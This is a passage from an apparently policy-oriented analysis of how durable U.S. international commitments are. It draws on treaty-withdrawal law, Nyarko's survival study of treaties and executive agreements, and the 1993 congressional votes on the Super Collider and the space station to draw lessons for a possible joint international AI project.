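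*Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026) describes other obstacles to a lawsuit. A plaintiff must show a particular injury, but climate change harms everyone. A state could point to flood damage, but it would struggle to connect that to the withdrawal because the convention contains no specific duty to cut emissions. Members of Congress might argue that Trump had nullified the Senate's vote. The law professor Curtis Bradley expected courts either to decline the case or to side with Trump. No court had stopped the withdrawal by mid-November 2026, when *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (EconoTimes, 2026) still reported that it would take effect on 27 February 2027.

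Courts might be equally reluctant to block a return, which would help a president who relied on the 1992 vote. But the threat of litigation could leave other governments unsure whether the United States was properly a member. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, predicts that this uncertainty will last beyond the current presidential term.

### What leaving and returning cost

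The lost money is the easiest harm to measure. The United States typically paid about 22% of the convention's core budget, according to Carbon Brief, but the second Trump administration stopped paying. It also cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries. The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions ever made to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, but paid it nothing in 2025.

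Private donors led by Michael Bloomberg promised to cover the gap in the convention's budget. They could do this because the convention's secretariat is fairly small. Donors would find it much harder to replace a major member's share of an AI data centre, and they could not replace its export licences at all.

The United States also failed to submit its compulsory emissions report in 2025 and sent no delegation to that year's climate summit. Outside researchers can estimate its carbon dioxide emissions from energy fairly closely, but emissions from farming and land use are much harder to work out.

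All these losses began while the United States was still a member of the convention, and most began while it was still in the Paris Agreement. They resulted from its failure to do its part as a member, and the formal exits added little to them. Paul Watkinson, a former French climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that formally leaving the convention would not change what the United States was likely to do. A longer notice period would have kept the country a member for longer without making it pay, report or attend.

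The effect on other countries is less clear. None has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The Congressional Research Service found that researchers disagreed about whether American withdrawal would raise emissions. In November 2024, before Trump's second exit, the UN reported that the ambition of national climate plans had stagnated, so that exit cannot have caused the stagnation.

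Evidence about lost American influence comes mostly from people involved in the negotiations. At the November 2026 summit in Turkey, 18 Democratic members of Congress attended as observers while the federal government stayed away. Ilana Seid, Palau's UN ambassador and chair of an alliance of small island states, said that no other big country was really trying to influence decisions in the same way (Naharnet's *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (2026)). Biniaz thinks that losing the United States as a broker could make agreement harder. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, expects better results without Trump's negotiators. The effect of an American absence may therefore depend on whether the delegation would have been cooperative or hostile.

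Claims about credibility are plausible but harder to test. Nevitt and Patel write that repeated exits have undermined American credibility, but they do not measure the damage. Representative Sean Casten, a Democrat who planned to attend the summit, told reporters that it was important not to be naive about the country's record (Al-Monitor, *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey*, 2026). Other governments had no power to keep the United States out, so its smooth return in 2021 does not show that they still trusted it.

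Other governments have specific reasons to doubt American targets. According to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, Obama promised to cut emissions by 26 to 28% from 2005 levels, and Biden promised 50 to 52% by 2030. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement after each promise. He has also repealed the legal finding that supported federal limits on greenhouse gases. A president who rejoined Paris in 2029 would have to restore that finding, or find another legal basis for cutting emissions, before other governments had much reason to believe a new target.

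## Whether ratified treaties last longer, and who can end them

American membership in the climate convention, which the Senate approved, has lasted much longer than American membership in the Paris Agreement, which the Senate did not approve. Two agreements are too few to show whether Senate approval made the difference. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. He found that ratified treaties ended much less often than executive agreements, but it is harder to tell whether the Senate's vote was the reason.

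### Measuring how long agreements last

The State Department publishes *Treaties in Force*, a list of the international agreements it considers binding on the United States. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended in the year it dropped off the list. Only 5% of the agreements, or about 400, were ratified treaties. The rest were executive agreements, and the list does not separate those Congress had authorized from those a president made alone.

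About 80% of the agreements were still in force when the data ended. The rest had lasted 7.3 years on average, but that figure is misleading because it leaves out the other 80%. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, which compares the number of agreements that ended each year with the number that could have ended. An agreement made in 2005 and still in force in 2012 contributes seven years of survival, without any guess about when it will end. The hazard is the yearly risk of ending, and the hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's.

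Nyarko's preferred model controlled for the partner country, the subject, the president who signed and the strength of that president's support in the Senate. For a typical agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan, Nyarko estimated a 0.15 probability that it would end within the period if it was a treaty, and 0.5 if it was an executive agreement.

Those two numbers are almost certainly cumulative hazards, which are sums of the yearly risks, rather than probabilities. The sum overstates the chance of an ending, because an agreement that ended in year five cannot end again in year twenty. A cumulative hazard of *H* corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), which gives about 14% for the treaty and 39% for the executive agreement. That gap is smaller than the one Nyarko reported but still large. The working paper's survival curves give nearly the same figures,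 0.14 and 0.4, although its text describes them differently. Spread over 30 years, the risk of ending is roughly 0.5% a year for the treaty and 1.7% a year for the executive agreement.

Nyarko also checked whether agreements that presidents had made alone explained the result. Older studies put these at 5 or 6% of the total. Treaties still lasted longer after Nyarko removed the shortest-lived 10% of executive agreements, on the assumption that presidents had made all of them alone.

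### Whether the Senate's vote makes the difference

Ratification might itself make an agreement last longer, for example because senators who voted for it would defend it later. Or presidents and senators might use treaties mainly for agreements that would have lasted anyway. If ratification is the cause, partners in a joint AI project should press for a treaty. Otherwise, pressing for one would add a very difficult vote but little security.

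Nyarko's own explanation is selection. It follows the political scientist Lisa Martin, who argued that presidents use treaties to signal commitment. Winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and concessions, so presidents are more willing to seek a treaty when they expect to keep the promise. On this theory, the treaty form shows what the signing president intends but does not hold anyone to it. Partners in a long project have more reason to worry about the next president's intentions, which the treaty form does not show.

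If Martin is right, a treaty should be a stronger signal when the president has little support in the Senate and ratification takes more political effort. Nyarko's 2018 working paper tested this by dividing the agreements according to the president's Senate support. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was 73% lower than an executive agreement's when support was low (coefficient −1.315) and 69% lower when it was high (coefficient −1.171).

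The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. Nyarko called the test preliminary because every treaty in the period needed votes from both parties, which meant ratification was never easy. The 2019 article in the *American Journal of International Law* does not include the two coefficients.

Controlling for subject and country removes some of the selection bias. Treaties made up 94% of extradition agreements but 1% of defence agreements, so a raw comparison would have confused the effect of an agreement's form with that of its subject. But two tax agreements with the same country can still differ in importance or in how long the governments meant them to last, and Nyarko had no measure of either.

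The president does not always choose the form, either. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, one of several replies published with the article, points to two nuclear agreements with Moscow, SALT II in 1979 and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty in 2002. American senators insisted on a treaty in both cases. Russia wanted the 2002 agreement to be legally binding, but an executive agreement would also have met that demand. Swaine found few cases in which a foreign government had demanded the U.S. Senate's approval. One was the Philippines, during negotiations over American military bases, and the Philippine Senate ended that deal.

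If foreign governments thought a Senate vote protected them, they would probably ask for one more often. But some may not have asked because they knew the Senate would probably reject the treaty.

Domestic politics can also lead presidents to send the Senate their least demanding agreements. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, draws this hypothesis from the reply by Margaret Taylor, who had worked on treaties as a lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Taylor compared the UN disability convention, the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal. The Obama administration sent the Senate only the disability convention, which it had promoted as a restatement of existing American law. Cohen suggests that presidents may risk a Senate vote when losing it would matter least. Treaties chosen this way would tend to last because they require so little.

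### What the study counts as an ending

*Treaties in Force* shows that an agreement has ended but not why. As Swaine notes, the United States or the other side may have withdrawn, the term may have run out, or the parties may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only a US withdrawal is clearly a reversal. Conversely, an agreement can stay on the list for decades after one side has stopped honouring it.

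The most damaging criticism, from Koremenos (2019) in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, is that Nyarko did not control for how long the parties meant an agreement to last. She examined 76 American agreements from a random sample of those registered with the UN. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with unpredictable conditions.

Her examples include American sales of surplus crops to Taiwan. The two governments made four successive agreements in about a decade, changing the crops and quantities as markets moved. Under Nyarko's method, this series would count as several failures, although the cooperation never stopped. Similarly, coffee exporters could not have agreed on permanent quotas in 1962 because African producers expected to grow. They accepted quotas for a fixed term and renegotiated them three times by 1983, when Brazil's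 share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

A joint AI project would face at least as much uncertainty as the coffee trade, so its members might accept demanding obligations for five years that they would refuse for thirty. Koremenos adds that states may accept an indefinite treaty because it is vague and requires little of them. That description also fits the climate convention.

The data also stop in 2012, before the exits that matter most here. The Iran deal would not have been included anyway, because it was not legally binding. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the climate convention were all ratified and would have counted as still in force. President Trump has since left the first two and given notice on the third. Counting these three exits would barely change the average across about 400 treaties. But a joint AI project would have more in common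 with these three treaties than with an extradition treaty, so the average is a poor guide to its prospects.

### The case for approval by both houses

Before Nyarko's study, Hathaway argued that congressional-executive agreements are more reliable than treaties, and that the United States should use them for nearly everything it now does by treaty. She gave two main reasons.

Many treaties need an implementing law, so a treaty can win a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then stall in the House. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can approve the deal and pass the implementing law in one vote. This would be a considerable advantage for an AI project that needed new rules on chip exports or model testing.

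Hathaway's second reason was that presidents would usually find it harder to leave an agreement that both houses had approved, because Congress would have to take part in the withdrawal. Presidents routinely withdraw from treaties on their own.

The answers to this second argument are fairly strong. Most international agreements contain a withdrawal clause, and a president can invoke it whatever the agreement's form in American law. Curtis Bradley has argued that anyone who accepts a president's power to withdraw from treaties unilaterally has no good reason to deny the same power over congressional-executive agreements. Past practice supports him. Presidents withdrew the United States from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO without asking Congress, which had approved joining both.

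Nyarko and Hathaway were comparing different things, so Nyarko's main result doesn't settle the matter against Hathaway. Hathaway was mostly concerned with the rare agreements that Congress approves after negotiators have finished, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement. For most congressional-executive agreements, Congress authorized a whole class of deals in advance, sometimes decades earlier, and never voted on the particular one. According to Cohen, Nyarko's published article found that agreements approved afterwards may last about as long as treaties, and that those authorized in advance tend to end sooner.

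This is probably the study's most useful result for a joint AI project. It suggests that agreements may last longer when legislators vote specifically on the finished agreement, whether approval takes two-thirds of the Senate or a majority in each house. The evidence is thin, because few agreements were approved by a majority in each house and most of those concerned trade. Selection could also explain this result as easily as it explains the one for treaties. Still, partners who could not get 67 senators would have some reason to ask for a vote in both houses rather than rely on a general law that already allows the executive to cooperate with foreign governments on research.

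### The Supreme Court's only treaty-exit case

The Supreme Court has only once considered a president's power to end a treaty, and it did not decide the question. In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing and end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to leave on a year's notice, and Carter did not ask for the Senate's approval. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him.

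A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of either two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses to end the treaty, but an appeals court reversed the ruling. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices considered the dispute a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Justice Lewis Powell thought courts could decide such a dispute, but only after Congress had confronted the president. The Senate had debated a resolution claiming a role in ending defence treaties but had never taken a final vote on it. Only Justice William Brennan would have decided the merits, and in Carter's favour.

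Powell's opinion matters today because Congress has since done what he found missing and passed laws restricting particular withdrawals.

In 2018 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the law in its *Restatement (Fourth)* of foreign relations law. It concluded that, by established practice, a president may act alone to withdraw from a treaty if the treaty's terms or international law permit withdrawal. It did not conclude that this power is exclusive to the president, so it left open whether Congress can limit it by statute.

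Koh rejects this starting point and argues that leaving an agreement should require the same kind of approval as joining it, which he calls the mirror principle. Under this principle, a president could have left the Paris Agreement without Congress, since Obama joined it that way, but would need the approval of Congress or the Senate to leave the climate convention. A president would also need the consent of both houses to end an AI project that both had approved.

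Requiring two-thirds of the Senate to approve leaving a treaty is attractive to partners, but it has serious drawbacks. 34 senators could keep the country in an agreement that the president and most of Congress opposed, or one that the other side was violating. Allowing an ordinary act of Congress as an alternative, as the district judge did in *Goldwater*, would largely solve this. The larger obstacle is that presidents have ended treaties alone for nearly a century, usually without much protest from Congress.

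Courts in two other countries have imposed a rule close to Koh's. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could give notice to leave the European Union, and Parliament passed one within two months. In February 2017 a South African court held that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliamentary approval, and the government withdrew its notice. Requiring the legislature's consent stopped South Africa's exit and briefly delayed the UK's, but it protects an agreement only while the legislature wants to keep it.

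### The Open Skies law of 2019

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. By 2019 members of Congress expected Trump to leave it, so that year's defence authorization act required the secretaries of defence and state to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave the other members notice of withdrawal. The secretaries also had to state that leaving was in the national security interest and that they had consulted the other members, but the act did not give Congress a veto.

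Trump signed the act in December 2019. On 22 May 2020 his administration gave the treaty partners notice without waiting the 120 days. The treaty required six months' notice, so American membership ended on 22 November, less than three weeks after Trump lost the election.

If the administration had notified Congress on 22 May and then waited the required 120 days, it could not have given notice to the other members until 19 September, and the exit would have taken effect on 19 March 2021. By then Joe Biden, who had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, would have been president for two months and could have cancelled the notice. Because the exit was already complete when he took office, he faced the harder choice of whether to rejoin. In May 2021 his administration decided not to seek a return, citing Russian violations.

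The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, defended the decision four months after the notice went out. It argued that the Constitution gives the president exclusive power to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy, including the power to decide when to use a treaty's withdrawal clause, so Congress could not make the president wait. The *Restatement* had left that question open.

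No court ruled on the dispute. In Krepon's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the Georgetown law professor David Koplow considered whether the other members could avoid the legal effects of the American exit, but in practice they carried on without the United States. Foreign governments gain little by insisting that a country is still a member when its president says it has left.

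### The NATO law of 2023

Congress wrote a much stronger law for NATO, section 1250A of the defence authorization act that Biden signed in December 2023. Its sponsors were Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state. The law forbids a president to suspend American membership or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars the use of federal money to support an unapproved withdrawal and requires the president to consult the foreign affairs committees and notify them at least 180 days before acting.

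The treaty itself also requires a year's notice, which a departing member gives to the United States government, the treaty's official record-keeper. An American president would therefore send the notice to his own State Department, and no outside official could refuse it for breaching American law.

If a president ignored section 1250A, a court would have a better reason to intervene than it had in 1979, because Congress has now taken the position that Powell said was missing. Under a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952 and courts still use, presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with an act of Congress. In 2012 the Supreme Court also held that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges, even when the statute concerns foreign affairs. The statute in that case let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel listed on their passports as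 their place of birth. When the case returned to the Court in 2015, the president won, because the justices found that he alone had the power to recognise foreign states. So a court could agree to rule on a withdrawal and still side with the president. The executive would probably repeat its Open Skies argument, which would be stronger against a ban than against a waiting period.

Someone would first have to be entitled to sue, and the law does not name anyone. The candidates are not promising.

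Individual members of Congress would probably fail if they sued to stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that members generally cannot sue over a loss of power that belongs to the whole legislature. A district court relied on that decision in 2002 when it dismissed a suit by 32 House members challenging President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

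The House or the Senate, suing as a body, would have a better claim, though still an uncertain one. Either chamber would need a majority to authorize the suit, so a president whose party controlled both would be unlikely to face one. A private company, such as a defence contractor that lost a NATO order, could also try to sue. It would have a definite financial loss, but it would have to show that the withdrawal caused the loss and that a court could remedy it.

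Judges might also hesitate because a court can order an official to withdraw a letter but cannot easily make a president behave as an ally.

The law has not yet been tested, although Trump came closer to testing it in 2026. On 1 April he told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). He was angry that the allies had not helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but he did not announce a withdrawal. The law may have helped to restrain him, but so may the military and political disadvantages of leaving, and there is no way to tell how much each mattered.

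Some members of Congress apparently consider the 2023 law inadequate. On 24 September the Democrat Jimmy Panetta and the Republican Joe Wilson introduced the NATO Shield Act (Raufoglu 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). It would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and explain the legal basis, strategic reasons and likely consequences. Any step towards withdrawal would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill would give Congress earlier warning of an exit, but it would face the same constitutional objection as the existing law. A lapse under American law would not necessarily cancel a notice that the president had already given to the allies.

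Partners may start to protect themselves long before any court rules. In *NATO's New Reality*, a Kyiv Post opinion piece, Woloshyn (2026) argued that trust in American protection had been shaken, fairly or not, and that it was time to prepare for a new reality. Section 1250A could not remove that doubt even if every court upheld it. NATO's founding treaty requires each member to respond to an attack on another with the action it "deems necessary", so a president has wide discretion over how much help to send. A similar law could keep the United States formally in a joint AI project, but the president could still delay sending the chips.

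## The super collider and the space station before Congress in 1993

A law against withdrawing from a project does not oblige Congress to pay for it. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted on the country's two biggest science projects. On 23 June it voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station, and the next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the Department of Energy was building in Texas. Canada, Japan and nine European countries had agreed to help build the station, whereas the collider had almost no foreign money. The two votes therefore look like a test of whether foreign partners can protect a project from a hostile legislature.

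Bill Clinton, who had become president that January, supported both projects. The danger came from the House, which had 114 new members and was in a budget-cutting mood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote*.

Some accounts give the wrong dates for the votes. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, is dated 22 June, before either vote took place. The roll calls in Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 253* and *103rd Congress > House > Vote 262* confirm that the votes were on 23 and 24 June. Voteview counts the station vote as 216 to 211, apparently because it leaves out the delegates from Washington, D.C., and the territories, whom House rules then allowed to vote on amendments. Among full members, the station probably survived by five votes rather than one.

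### The collider's rising cost

The collider would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring and made them collide, so that physicists could study the debris. In 1987 the Energy Department told Congress that the collider would cost $5.3 billion. By January 1991 the estimate had risen to $8.25 billion. In May 1993 Rezendes, testifying for GAO, told a House committee that the total would exceed $11 billion (*Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule*, 1993).

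Part of the latest increase came from counting about $1.2 billion that the 1991 estimate had left out, including nearly half the cost of the two main detectors, which the department had expected to cover from other sources. Another part came from Clinton's first budget, which spread the federal payments over more years to lower the annual bill. This delayed completion by three years and added at least $1.6 billion in overheads and inflation, which gave opponents a larger total to attack. The laboratory had calculated that at $550 million a year it could never finish the collider, because overheads and inflation would eventually consume most of the money.

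The project was also poorly managed. In August 1992 the main construction subcontractor was 51% over budget on the work it had done, and the laboratory still lacked a working system for tracking costs.

### The search for foreign money

The Energy Department planned to raise $1.7 billion abroad for the super collider. By the end of September 1992 it had obtained about $15 million, less than 1% of the goal, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). Even that figure included discounts on parts. The department paid Chinese and Russian laboratories up to half the American price and counted the difference as a foreign contribution. For one component valued at $7.7 million, it paid China $3.2 million and recorded a Chinese contribution of $4.5 million.

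Other countries offered little more. India pledged $50 million in equipment but had signed agreements for only about $1 million of it. South Korea proposed to send scientists and engineers to be trained, but the department wanted it to donate magnets. Korean companies might have given a prototype in return for paid orders or a guaranteed chance to bid for them, but the department refused both. Western European governments had committed most of their physics money to CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, which was planning its own collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

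That left Japan, from which the department needed more than $1 billion. Japanese officials told GAO that they would contribute only if both the administration and Congress strongly supported the project. But in June 1992 the House had voted 232 to 181 to end the collider, and it had survived only because the Senate insisted on continuing it.

Congress, meanwhile, was waiting for Japan to join. By January 1993 the department was confident of raising only $400 million abroad, which left American taxpayers to pay $1.3 billion more than planned. Japan stayed out because it doubted that Congress would keep paying, which is the commitment problem from the data-centre example. Here the problem also reinforced itself, because Japan's absence gave Congress another reason to stop.

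The United States had also sought partners late, well after making the key engineering decisions, according to *U.S. Experience in International Collaboration* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. Foreign governments could help pay for an American machine on an American site, but they had little say over its design.

### How the House ended the collider

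Most of the work was in Texas, which had promised $875 million. AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) lists the 150 members who voted to keep the project, 28 of whom were Texans. Those 28 were almost the whole Texas delegation, but the collider needed nearly 200 votes from other states.

The collider's location does not fully explain why it lost support in the House. The Department of Energy chose Texas in November 1988, and the following June the House still rejected a cut to the collider's funding by 330 to 93, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 108*. By 1993 the cost had risen, the expected foreign money was missing, and the politics of the deficit had changed. Jim Slattery, the Kansas Democrat who proposed ending the project, told the House that the vote was about money, according to AIP's *Selections from House Debate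 on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, argued that one project in one branch of physics was crowding out the rest of American science.

The money already spent on the super collider protected it less than auditors had expected. GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider*, from April 1992, said that funding was more likely to continue as investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not help. By the time the project ended, the United States had spent $2.2 billion and dug 15 miles of tunnel. But about $9 billion of the cost was still to come, so a member of Congress who wanted to cut spending could save far more by cancelling the project than the country had already spent on it.

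The Senate tried to rescue the collider again, voting 57 to 42 on 30 September to keep it, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on $640 million for the coming year. But on 19 October the House defeated a motion that would have avoided a direct vote on the collider, then voted 282 to 143 to instruct its negotiators to end the project (AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993)). The Senate gave way, and the final bill provided $640 million to begin shutting the project down (Los Angeles Times, *Terminating the Super Collider*), the same amount Clinton had requested to continue building it.

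Texas had the most to lose of the outside partners. It had invested about $500 million in the super collider, and six months after the cancellation it was still negotiating with the Energy Department over how much it would get back, according to GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994).

### American credibility and the LHC

During the June debate Norman Mineta, a California Democrat, warned that abandoning the collider would damage the government's credibility abroad. Little later evidence supports this. When the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed foreign space officials for its 1995 study, nearly all of them questioned American reliability, but they cited a much older case. In 1979 NASA and the European Space Agency had begun a joint mission to send two spacecraft over the poles of the Sun. Two years later NASA cancelled the American spacecraft to help close a budget gap, and the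 Europeans could not get the decision reversed. The study noted that partners might also cite the episode to get better terms.

Space officials would remember a space mission, so their answers do not show how physicists felt. But no foreign government had lost much money on the collider, and the Europeans had a rival machine to build. American physicists had more reason to worry. In 1994 a panel advising the Energy Department recommended joining the LHC, partly because doing so could strengthen American "credibility as a capable host" for large projects. The panel evidently thought this credibility needed strengthening, although it did not measure any damage.

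Foreign partners were still complaining in 2008, when Albrecht Wagner, the German laboratory director, told Physics Today that the United States had repeatedly and abruptly withdrawn support from its partners. He cited an international experiment in California that ended early because of budget cuts, and an airborne observatory that NASA had nearly abandoned after 12 years of work with Germany. John Marburger, President Bush's science adviser, found it hard to make a sweeping case against the United States because it had so many partnerships. If the collider's cancellation hurt the country's reputation, it was one of a long series of incidents that did.

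The terms on which the United States joined the LHC do not suggest severe damage either. CERN normally charged non-member countries only for their own experimental teams and equipment, but it asked the United States to help pay for the accelerator as well because nearly 500 American physicists were involved in the LHC's detectors. In 1995 the Energy Department was expected to recommend about $40 million a year for a decade, far less than the $640 million it had wanted for the super collider in a single year.

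American and CERN officials initialled a preliminary agreement in February 1997. James Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House science committee, objected that it limited the liability of CERN's members if costs rose but gave the United States no such limit. CERN accepted changes in June, as Sensenbrenner recounted in AIP's *Science Committee Chairman Sensenbrenner on International Science Cooperation* (1998). The United States thus won safeguards against its partners' cost overruns less than four years after abandoning its own collider. Sensenbrenner does not mention any safeguards for CERN against another American cancellation, but he was describing his own success and had little reason to mention concessions.

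This is partly because an American default would have been less dangerous to CERN than to a project based in the United States. CERN wanted American money, but the LHC was a European machine on a European site. The loss of credibility may have mattered most for projects that other countries no longer wanted the United States to host, and the LHC negotiations provide no evidence about those.

### The station's partners and its votes

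President Reagan proposed the space station in 1984 and invited other countries to take part. In 1988 Canada, Japan and nine European countries signed an agreement to supply equipment worth about $8 billion in total at their own expense (Smith (2001), in *Space Stations*). Europe and Japan would build laboratory modules, and Canada would build a robotic arm.

NASA kept control of everything the station needed to function except Canada's arm, and Canada had agreed to hand over the hardware and plans if it left. This protected the station against a change of government in a partner country, but did not protect the partners against one in the United States. The United States could carry on without a European laboratory, but the Europeans would have nowhere to attach their laboratory if the United States stopped.

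By 1993 Congress had provided $11.4 billion for the space station, which was originally estimated to cost $8 billion in total, but NASA had built little hardware and launched none of it. The station thus had many of the collider's weaknesses, but the House treated the two very differently.

| Vote | Station: keep–end | Collider: keep–end |
|---|---|---|
| House, June 1989 (on a funding cut) | – | 330–93 |
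| House, 1991 | 240–173 | – |
| House, 1992 | 237–181 | 181–232 |
| Senate, 1992 | 63–34 | 62–32 |
| House, 23 and 24 June 1993 | 216–215 | 150–280 |
| House, 28 June 1993 | 220–196 | – |
| Senate, September 1993 | 59–40 | 57–42 |
| House, 19 October 1993 | – | 143–282 |
| House, July 1998 | 323–109 | – |

The station had the same foreign partners in 1991, 1992 and June 1993, but its support in the House fell from 240 votes to 216. The partners' commitments may have prevented a larger fall, but they were not enough to make the station safe.

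The one-vote result was on NASA's authorization, not its appropriation, and a loss would not necessarily have ended the station. The Senate could still have tried to revive it, as it had revived the collider the year before. The House voted on the appropriation on 28 June, and the station won by 24 votes.

NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, credited the wider margin to lobbying, but the vote totals suggest it was partly due to absences. Supporters gained only four votes, while opponents lost 19. That would fit four members changing sides and 15 opponents missing an unusual Monday session, although the totals don't show what individual members did. AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) also mentioned absences as a possible cause.

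### Did Russia save the station?

On 2 September 1993 the White House announced a preliminary agreement to build the station jointly with Russia. NASA expected that with Russia's participation it would save $2 billion, finish the station a year earlier and have room for six crew members instead of four. The United States would pay Russia $400 million over four years. The deal also gave the station a foreign-policy purpose, since the administration wanted to support Russia's economy and discourage it from exporting missile technology.

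This agreement came more than two months after the station's narrow escape, so it cannot have decided the June votes, though the prospect of it might have. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Rep. John Lewis, Space Station Savior, Passes Away* (2020), the White House fully supported the station by then, especially because Russia might join. Even if few members of the House were thinking about Russia, that possibility could have made Clinton's staff lobby harder. The Los Angeles Times report on the 23 June vote mentioned the deficit, jobs and American leadership, but not Russia. This omission is only weak evidence against a Russian effect, because a newspaper report cannot cover every member's reasons.

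The margin was one vote, so each of the 216 supporting votes was decisive, including Lewis's, which SpacePolicyOnline calls the deciding one. Anything that won over a single member was decisive too. Russia, lobbying and local jobs may all have been necessary to the result, so the result is a poor guide to how much each mattered.

The Senate vote of 21 September is a better test, because it followed the Russian announcement. Senators voted 59 to 40 to keep the station. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat who had consistently opposed the station, now supported it because he thought the partnership would help stabilise Russia and keep its hardware from other buyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Bid to Halt U.S.-Russia Space Station*. But President Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament on the day of the vote, and critics in the Senate argued that such an unstable country would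 be an unreliable partner.

Harkin is the only senator whom the newspaper describes as switching because of Russia, but the station would have lost only if about ten supporters had voted the other way. A comparison with the collider also suggests that Russia had a small effect. Between 1992 and September 1993, the station lost four supporters in the Senate and gained six opponents. The collider, which had no new partner, lost five supporters and gained ten opponents. If Senate support for the two projects would otherwise have changed by the same amount, Russia's involvement changed only a few votes.

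### Redesign, lobbying and contracts

The redesign gave wavering members a reason to let the station continue. In February 1993 Clinton had ordered NASA to cut planned five-year spending on the station from $14.4 billion to no more than $9 billion. NASA could not cut that far, but Clinton accepted a design costing $10.5 billion. Louis Stokes, the Ohio Democrat in charge of NASA's budget in the House, supported the station on condition that NASA also reform its management, as he explained in AIP's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993). The administration could thus present the station as a cheaper project, while it had made the collider more expensive by slowing the schedule. Still, the House had supported an older and costlier station by a much larger margin in 1992, so the redesign can at best have limited the loss of support.

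Goldin made more than 100 calls in the 36 hours before the first vote, and Vice President Gore went to the Capitol to speak to about two dozen members. Before the second vote, Gore summoned more than two dozen new Democrats who had opposed the station to a meeting at the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs Smaller Space Station*. Such lobbying could easily have been decisive when the margin was one vote, but it would have been much less use to the collider, which lost by 130.

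Contracts seem to me the best explanation for the station's greater support. Station work was concentrated in Alabama, Florida and Texas, but two of the three main contractors were in California, with station contracts worth more than $6 billion. Of California's 52 members, 33 voted for the station and only 18 for the collider. Nearly all of Florida's 23 members voted for the station, but only 10 supported the collider. These two states account for much of the 66-vote gap between the projects.

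Even so, jobs did not decide every vote. Anthony Beilenson, a California Democrat, voted against the station even though he had many station workers in his district. Charles Schumer of New York ridiculed NASA for telling him that the station supported 153 jobs in his state. Spreading contracts widely helps a project only where the amounts are large enough for a member to notice.

Some members also supported one project and opposed the other. Tim Roemer of Indiana, who led the attempt to cancel the station, voted to keep the collider the next day. Sensenbrenner, who had spoken for the station, voted to end the collider. He later blamed the collider's cancellation on rising costs and the lack of foreign contributions, so the absence of foreign partners mattered to at least one member.

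### The price of Russian participation

The station became much safer from cancellation in later years. Opponents tried to end it in NASA funding bills 22 times from 1991 to 2000 and failed every time. In July 1998 they lost by 323 to 109, according to Government Executive's *Space station survives House vote*. Russia was by then a full partner, but the vote is weak evidence of Russia's influence because the federal deficit had nearly disappeared and the first parts of the station were only months from launch. Money already spent had not saved the collider when it was one-fifth complete, but past spending probably protects a project more once most of the hardware exists.

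Russia also created difficulties that the earlier partners could not have caused, because the United States now depended on it for guidance, crew quarters, fuel and the "lifeboats" that would bring astronauts home in an emergency. Russia was short of money and launched the station's main living quarters in July 2000, about two years late.

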